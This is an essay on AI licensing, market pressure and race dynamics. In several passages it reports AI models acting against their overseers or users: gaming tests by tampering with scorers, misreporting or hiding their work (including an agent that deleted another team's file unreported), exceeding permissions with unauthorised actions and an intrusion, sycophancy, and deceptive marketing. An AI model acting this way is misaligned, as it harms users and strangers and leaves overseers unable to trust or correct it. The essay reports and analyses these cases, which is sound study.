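In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as "silicone", though the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, another trained model changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The share of campaign statements containing populist language rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

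The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback. Its election figures likewise combine one model's gain with the other model's misbehaviour. The 14.0 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and in two of the three rounds of checking, the trained and untrained models scored the same. The social media result is much stronger for Qwen, whose disinformation nearly tripled, but Llama's disinformation fell.

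A repeat of the experiment used an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again on average, but disinformation in elections did not. Training a model for approval can therefore make it more deceptive without anyone intending it, but how much depends heavily on the model and the audience.

El and Zou tested whether their simulated shoppers resembled real ones by showing people pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, which is close to the simulated result. So the simulation predicted fairly well what persuades people before a purchase.

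El and Zou's simulation can't show what people do after they make a choice. A simulated shopper never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the seller lied about it being silicone, return it and leave a bad review. Rival sellers can't expose the lie, and nobody can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American ban on deceptive sales practices. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims against other knowledge and penalise false ones. This should work better for a watch case than for a campaign statement, because a shopper will eventually handle the product but a voter may never learn that a claim was false.

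In these markets, the AI developer's customers are sellers and candidates, not the people being misled. A seller who judges an AI model by how much it sells may have no complaint about a misleading pitch. Some developers do turn down this kind of business. OpenAI's service rejected the election task when the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable barrier to training for sales or for attention on social media.

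### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

A better example for the market argument is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

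Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the widespread complaints that followed, including reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

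Users and outside experts achieved this within days, without a court or a regulator. They did it mainly by complaining, and OpenAI didn't report that customers had left. The risk that they would leave may have made the company respond faster. But a monopolist might also have given in to public embarrassment, so the episode is only modest evidence for the effect of competition in particular.

The episode also shows how a company can misread its market. The faulty version scored better on OpenAI's own measures of customer satisfaction because they recorded whether people liked the answers in the short run. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Milder flattery had drawn far less protest. Cheng and colleagues found widespread flattery in 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that predated the update.

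### Whether buyers can choose a model that cheats less

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, cheat instead of doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

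Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. By changing supplier, a company could therefore replace an agent that cheats in most runs with one that cheats in fewer than one in a hundred. Buyers can also choose within one supplier's range, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. These differences count against the view that ordinary training is enough to align AI, because some developers have evidently dealt with the problem much better than others.

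This evidence doesn't show that customers caused the improvement. A developer might reduce cheating to keep buyers, but also because its researchers worry about where cheating leads, or because a model that fakes its results is useless for the developer's own work. The worst scores suggest that buyers don't reliably punish cheating. If they did, releasing a model that cheats in half its runs would be a costly mistake, yet Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9 percent.

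There is still no evidence that buyers act on such scores. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that most public information on model safety has come from the developers themselves, and that Gray Swan wants to help businesses judge the risk of adopting a particular model. The tracker is too new for any sales figures to reflect it. A useful test would be whether the worst-scoring models lose business customers over the next year, allowing for differences in price and ability. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which should make the scores harder to game if buyers start to use them.

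Supporters of licensing could cite parts of the ranking. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven best scores, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot are among the worst. But the two lowest-scoring models are closed models from large, well-funded companies that a licensing scheme would very probably have admitted.

### Lawsuits and the failure of Character.AI

Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions and was once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid a little over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval.

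Here the pressure came more from families and their lawyers than from customers choosing a better product. A vulnerable teenager is badly placed to judge whether a companion is doing them harm, so harmed users may not leave as a simple market theory would expect. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since start-ups fail for many reasons. The company says the service will keep running, without the accounts of users under 18, and the buyer presumably expects to find customers for it. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had also moved to block a sale of users' chats.

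Other companies may become more careful after seeing this, but the lawsuits came only after the deaths.

### Harms that customers never see

Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Whoever assigned the task would see only the extra space. If both teams worked for the same company, the company would bear the loss and might eventually trace it to the agent, but a customer would have no reason to look if the file belonged to strangers.

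Similar things have happened outside scripted scenarios. Stokel-Walker (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. In July 2026, an OpenAI system under internal test intruded on another company's systems (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Customers can't stop buying a model that isn't on sale, and they learn of such events only if the developer, the victim or an investigator makes them public. They might then trust the developer less, but its products may still be the best for their work.

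Customer pressure could still reduce hidden faults if they have the same cause as visible ones. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. A developer that wanted only to please its customers might therefore prevent worse behaviour too by training its models not to cheat. But if it penalised only the cheating it could detect, it might teach a model to hide the rest. Customers would find it very hard to tell which had happened, because they would see less cheating either way.

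### The model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission, even turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

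This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a more capable product without a government order, even while competing hard. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even if users' ratings looked good. The company acted on its internal tests in 2026 before customers had a chance to complain, whereas in 2025 it had put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts.

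It is harder to say how much market pressure influenced this decision. Both faults would have hurt paying customers, who need to know what an agent has done for them and don't want it to exceed its instructions. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which broadly fits Aschenbrenner's argument. It also had political reasons, since the decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems out of control and came while senators were drafting their bill on unsafe models. Outsiders can't separate these motives. Zeff also describes such a cancellation as rare.

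OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding the model back, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. That model went on to get the best score in Gray Swan's cheating test. A delay of a year, or a fault that harmed only strangers, would have been a harder test of the company's restraint. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk from internal use. Jain seems to have had this risk in mind when she said that development should be safe inside the company too, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

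### What buyers punish, tolerate and reward

Buyers are most likely to punish a fault when they can see it, dislike it and blame it on the product. Examples include an agent lying to its user about what work it has finished, and flattery so blatant that people share it as a joke or a warning. Competition probably helps with such faults, and a licensing scheme that left customers with only one or two suppliers would weaken the pressure to fix them.

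Customers seem to tolerate faults that are hard to detect or that hurt other people. Some large companies might pay for an agent that doesn't damage other people's files, to protect their reputation or avoid being sued. More competition among developers wouldn't make most customers less tolerant of these faults unless somebody else, such as an auditor or a court, made the harm visible or expensive.

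Buyers may reward moderate flattery, and sellers may reward persuasion that borders on deceit. Competition could make both worse, since a developer that gives them up risks losing business to one that doesn't. But a company with no rivals would also profit when people use its chatbot more often, so reducing the number of developers wouldn't remove this incentive. A licence would help with these faults only if the regulator tested for them, and the regulator could require the same tests without limiting who may build a model.

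## Whether a few developers are easier to oversee than many

Customers put little pressure on developers over faults that customers can't see or that hurt other people. Supporters of licensing want a regulator to apply that pressure, and they expect it to do this better with five companies to watch than with fifty. Their reasons concern inspection, security, agreement and competition, and some are much better supported than others.

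### What a regulator gains from a short list

A regulator with 60 technical staff could assign 12 of them to each of five developers. With 40 developers, it could assign only one or two people to each and would have many more data centres to visit. A team of 12 can follow a model from the planning of its training to its release and get to know the employees who would notice a problem first, while one or two people can do little more than read what the company sends them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories the government could test models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors would.

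Fewer developers also means fewer places from which to steal a model's weights. Suppose thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing from any one developer, and the attempts are independent. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 64 percent. With five, it is 23 percent. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) adds that a single large project could spend more on security and draw on the government's help, but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Merging the five developers into one would make theft more likely if the merged developer's annual risk rose above 23 percent.

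A small group should also find it easier than a large one to agree to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs" (The Irish Times, 2026). Three months later the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Developers found it easier to endorse a slower pace than to adopt one. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that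 the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Companies that can agree on pace might also agree on prices, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse".

### The race model

The remaining reason to want fewer developers is that they would feel less pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

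A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest, and when μ is 10, it helps a tenth as much as that rise.

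Suppose μ and e are both 1, and two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.5, because half of all wins end safely, so the team gains 0.005. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

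With five teams at the same safety level, the gain from cutting safety is still 0.005, but the loss falls to 0.002 because each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning. All five therefore keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. A team in a crowded race has less reason to be careful because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it will probably lose. In general, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

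The danger also depends on what the teams know. If each knows its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. The formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1:

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
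| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the danger here only when μ is 10 and each team knows just its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Reducing enmity also lowers the danger. If e falls to 0.5 in the worked example, the risk drops from 50 percent to zero with two teams and from 80 to 60 percent with five.

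### Which assumptions drive the result

The model has one finish line and one winner. If coming second were nearly as good, a team would gain little by cutting corners to come first. The national-security law site Lawfare published a critique of the race metaphor, arguing that AI competition has no end point, that rivals quickly copy what a leader discovers, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first seller. Barnett's picture of a long series of slightly better products fits that view. The assumption of a single winner is more plausible if AI begins to improve itself so fast that a short lead becomes permanent.

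In the model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose total safety. A real monopolist has investors and a budget, and it may underestimate the danger. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, so a team that builds an unreliable product loses no sales. The model supports the claim that rivalry can cause danger, but it provides no evidence about how a monopolist would behave.

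The finding that knowledge increases danger, which counts against more disclosure, depends on each team choosing once and being unable to react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a form of mutual restraint is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal capabilities until release, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Real developers revise their plans constantly, so this model is probably the better guide. A regulator could also inspect a firm's capabilities without telling its rivals.

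### How much the number matters

Gan estimated how the number of laboratories affects the risk of catastrophe, starting from an illustrative scenario with three laboratories. The scenario is based on a worked example that assumes development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. The risk falls to 53 percent with two laboratories and rises to 81 percent with four or five. Because the 75 percent is an assumption, these percentages aren't forecasts, but they are useful for comparing policies.

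A rule that made all three laboratories develop at the pace best for them jointly would cut the risk to 6 percent. It would also leave almost no computing power for capability research and stretch an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months. A common rule that could delay progress by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 percent, slightly lower than if one of the three competitors were removed. If only one laboratory adopted the strictest pace, its rivals would slow down a little and the risk would be 57 percent. In this scenario, a strict rule on pace can reduce the risk much more than having fewer firms would, but a mild rule reduces it only about as much.

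Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors can make the race more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even when they expect the result to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Extra resources for each firm then raise the risk. With few enough firms, extra resources can instead make development safer, because firms use them for safety work as well as speed. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as suggesting combining fewer competitors with more support for each. A licensing scheme would limit the number of competitors but would not provide that support.

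The gap between competitors may matter as much as their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, so three closely matched licence holders might race harder than a larger field with a clear leader.

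### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks a short list of developers would itself be dangerous. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues. It starts from the fact that advanced AI models are general-purpose tools, like computers and pens, so nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm. A regulator can therefore make a model "safe" only by denying the public direct access to the model and letting them use a restricted service instead, such as a chatbot.

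People inside the licensed companies would still have the whole model. They could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build its successor, so their advantage over everyone else would grow. Anyone who wanted power would try to steal the weights, bribe somebody for them, or take charge of a licensed company or the department that grants licences. Howard expected the technology to end up with large companies, governments and criminals, while people who obeyed the law went without. He thought the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

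Howard concedes that his objection matters much less if progress in AI stalls. Licences would then be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, but society could tolerate that. His argument is strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also what supporters of licensing fear, so they can't answer him by saying that he underestimates AI.

Howard's alternative, regulating the use of AI but not its development, is weaker. He argued that a model can't harm anyone until somebody uses it, but a rule covering only products on sale would have missed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents during testing, which affected at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Howard also thought society had plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Progress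 since then has undermined that reason for waiting but made his worry about concentrated power more urgent.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued that a few private companies were already deciding who could work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he notes that a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars to train, and that the universities whose research made these systems possible can barely get access to them. He also describes an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski was troubled less by the policy than by the company's assumption that it had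 the right to make that decision.

Konwinski's examples come from a market without licences, so refusing to license AI wouldn't solve the problem he describes. A licence could help if it required companies to treat outside researchers fairly, but it would make matters worse if it closed off the alternatives to those companies. Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons, open to scientists from many institutions, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. A scheme that gave training licences only to established companies would prevent the commons from doing that work.

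### One flaw in thousands of products

Concentration can also spread a single flaw to many applications. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan call this monoculture, after the practice of growing only one crop. They observed in 2023 that thousands of applications already relied on GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in all of them.

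The same thing can happen with errors of judgement. Suppose five employers each use AI to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects one good candidate in ten. If the systems err independently, all five reject the same good candidate only once in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model and it judges an application the same way each time, they all reject the same one in ten. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a few developers could decide which opinions chatbots may express and gradually influence what millions of people think.

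How much licensing would worsen this depends on how customers divide their business among developers. Fifty developers give little protection if nearly everyone buys from the same one, or if all fifty train on similar data and make similar mistakes. A single supplier can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once if it runs the model on its own servers. That helps with a known weakness, but much less with a bias that the supplier hasn't noticed or doesn't want to fix.

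Rivals and independent researchers are the people most likely to notice a developer's security flaws or wrongdoing. Howard quotes experts at Stanford and Princeton who warned that security flaws might go undiscovered if outsiders couldn't examine a model. Forethought argues that with fewer independent experts, a developer could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to whoever controls the project. Outsiders can still test a closed model through its public interface, as Gray Swan did in its cheating tests, but they can't examine its weights or test a model that the developer uses only internally. Rival developers have the staff and computing power to check technical claims, and they also offer jobs to employees who expose wrongdoing. If only two companies did frontier work, a whistleblower who left one could continue that work only at the other.

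### Whether merging developers would end the race

Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. The most extreme version would be a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. Such a project would go well beyond licensing, but it is a test case for whether having fewer developers relieves the pressure to race.

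Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the merged project could still compete and regulation could restrain the companies if they stayed separate. The merger would also end some useful competition, in which companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

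The effect on rivalry with China is less clear. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to be careful in the final stages of development. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans. American politicians might also find it difficult to pause a project they had created to beat China.

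In the race model, a merger could leave the danger unchanged. When no team's capability is known, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If μ is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 percent risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. A merger would therefore reduce risk only if the number of teams fell by a larger factor than their enmity rose.

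A merger of American laboratories would leave the Chinese ones in place and might make the contest between the two countries more hostile. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in a sample cited by *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and American organisations released 68. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind, and that racing encourages secrecy.

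Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and tie the developer closely to the government. The researchers stressed that they could easily be wrong. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thinks it much higher might reasonably accept more concentration to reduce that risk. Forethought has since examined an international project, including one modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up to share communications satellites. Such a project would directly address rivalry between states, but only if the rivals joined.

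### What a licence would add to five laboratories

Cost has already produced much of the concentration that a licence is supposed to create. In 2023 Howard argued that any large company could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train a leading model. By 2026 Konwinski put the cost in the billions, and Khan counted about five frontier laboratories. The number is larger under broader definitions, and *Artificial Intelligence* reports a concentration index equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. But the five American developers that signed the White House accord are few enough for a regulator to know well.

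Freezing the number of developers would do little to slow the race. In the race model, with μ and e at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, excluding a sixth team keeps the risk at 80 percent instead of 83 percent. In Gan's scenario, the risk is the same with four laboratories as with five, because four laboratories already put nearly all their computing power into capability research. A government would have to close or merge existing companies to get the large reductions in risk that these models show with two developers, and few licensing proposals suggest doing so.

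Licensing would also make today's concentration last longer. If training became cheaper, new developers could enter an open market, but under licensing they would need permission first. Khan warns that even compulsory audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays.

Having only a few companies hasn't given the government a clear view inside them either. Developers have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, test models before release, but only voluntarily. In June 2026 Khan wrote that the government lacked the access, methods and specialist staff it needed to evaluate frontier models on its own. Under OpenAI's proposed law, CAISI would have to test models before release but couldn't block their release, and a developer could release a model if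 the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Companies would also write their own safety reports and decide what to black out. The outside auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether the report was complete.

The public learned of the July break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. An inspector with a right of entry might have found out independently, and a government can create that right with or without a licensing system. Licensing also lets the government threaten to close a company that refuses entry. That threat is less credible when there are very few companies, because withdrawing one of two licences would leave customers with a monopoly.

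A licence would be most useful for imposing conditions on every frontier developer, such as inspection, strong security for weights and perhaps a common limit on pace. The state could impose these without picking a few developers to license. Forethought itself suggests that separate projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Such a body could approve any developer that met its conditions.

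## Deciding who needs a licence

A licensing law has to specify who needs a licence, whether the government wants only three licensed developers or as many as meet its conditions. It does so by setting a threshold above which a licence is required. The threshold can be based on the compute that goes into a model, the money a company earns or spends, or what the model can do.

A badly placed threshold does more damage in a licensing law than in a disclosure law. A disclosure law that covers a company by mistake makes it write an unnecessary report, but a licensing law would make it stop work. Licensing is under discussion in Congress, where Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

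### Counting the arithmetic of training

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model with the formula C = 6ND. C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 42 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP.

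In many recent models, only some of the parameters process each token, and N should count only those. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, needs 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would make the estimate 20 times too high.

A major advantage of basing a training licence on compute is that developers can estimate it before they start. They have already chosen the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D), so they can tell the regulator roughly how much compute the run will use. Afterwards, the regulator can compare the developer's logs with the number of chips and the time they ran.

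Outsiders have much less information. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute of models whose developers publish few details, sometimes working backwards from benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but an error of that size would put the true figure as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26.

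President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws use 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have enacted their laws.

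By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. It estimated that only two of the 33 were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both totals must be higher now, because models are never removed from the list. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At that price, a billion dollars buys roughly 10^27 FLOP. If Konwinski is right that a new frontier model costs billions, the leading developers have probably gone well past both thresholds.

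The lower line includes many models that nobody would now call frontier, such as the original GPT-4 and one from the oil company Aramco. A start-up could also afford to reach it, since 10^25 FLOP would cost around $10 million at the same price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a bill that Anthropic had drafted, because the bill used this line and would eventually cover far smaller companies.

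Some laws narrow the group by also describing the kind of model they cover. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill in Congress, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with conditions such as being broadly capable. Such a condition can exempt a huge weather model. It can also exempt a specialised biology model, which is presumably why the 2023 order set a separate threshold for those.

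### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Legislators used compute as an indirect measure of danger because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why that connection has weakened.

When lawmakers first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used about 99 percent of the training budget. By 2025, industry observers thought later stages used 10 to 20 percent. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It can add a lot of skill for relatively little compute, so two models with the same total may differ widely in ability. The formula C = 6ND also leaves out the compute the model uses to generate its attempts. A law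 can include reinforcement learning in the total, as recent drafts in Congress do, but the total will still be a worse guide to what a model can do than it was when pretraining used nearly all the compute.

A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the model with 400 billion parameters spends 4 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer of 500 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may make the answer far better without adding to the training total. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this method prominent, and other leading developers soon copied it. Within a few months, its small successor o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although Epoch AI thinks the mini models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A company can also run hundreds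 of small models together on one job, each of which may be below the threshold. Legislators could count the compute spent on running models too, but then a harmless model could cross the threshold just because many people use it.

Distillation weakens the link further. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and somebody trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes another 4 × 10^24, so the total is less than half the European threshold even if the law counts both. The smaller model won't match the larger one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks the text covers. A compute threshold can therefore cover the first developer to reach an ability but not those who copy it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that better training methods have a similar effect even without copying, since leading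 laboratories have built sophisticated models with less compute than earlier models needed.

People can disagree about what counts toward a model's total training compute. If a run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP crashes and the developer repeats 2 × 10^25 of the work, it is unclear whether the run has crossed the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the compute that generates artificial training data, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a large one. They accept that a law could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

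They also admit that nobody has found a better technical property of models to use. Compute is still a reasonable first filter, because very few organisations have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but it's a much poorer way to decide which of two models is more dangerous.

### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies. American law tends to regulate medicines one product at a time, since a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers.

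Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and they don't say what a covered company should have to do. The requirements could range from publishing information to getting an operating licence for each site, as in nuclear power.

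A licensing threshold based on a developer's spending covers everything a large developer does, including its small and unreleased models. It also covers dangers that can't be seen by examining a model, such as careless handling of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages the safety systems. Officials don't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Companies also change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators to follow.

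Accountants can check spending and revenue, but there will be disputes. A developer that buys $900 million of chips and uses half of them to serve customers has to decide how much of the cost was research. It might also split its spending among several companies to avoid needing a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that this kind of split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

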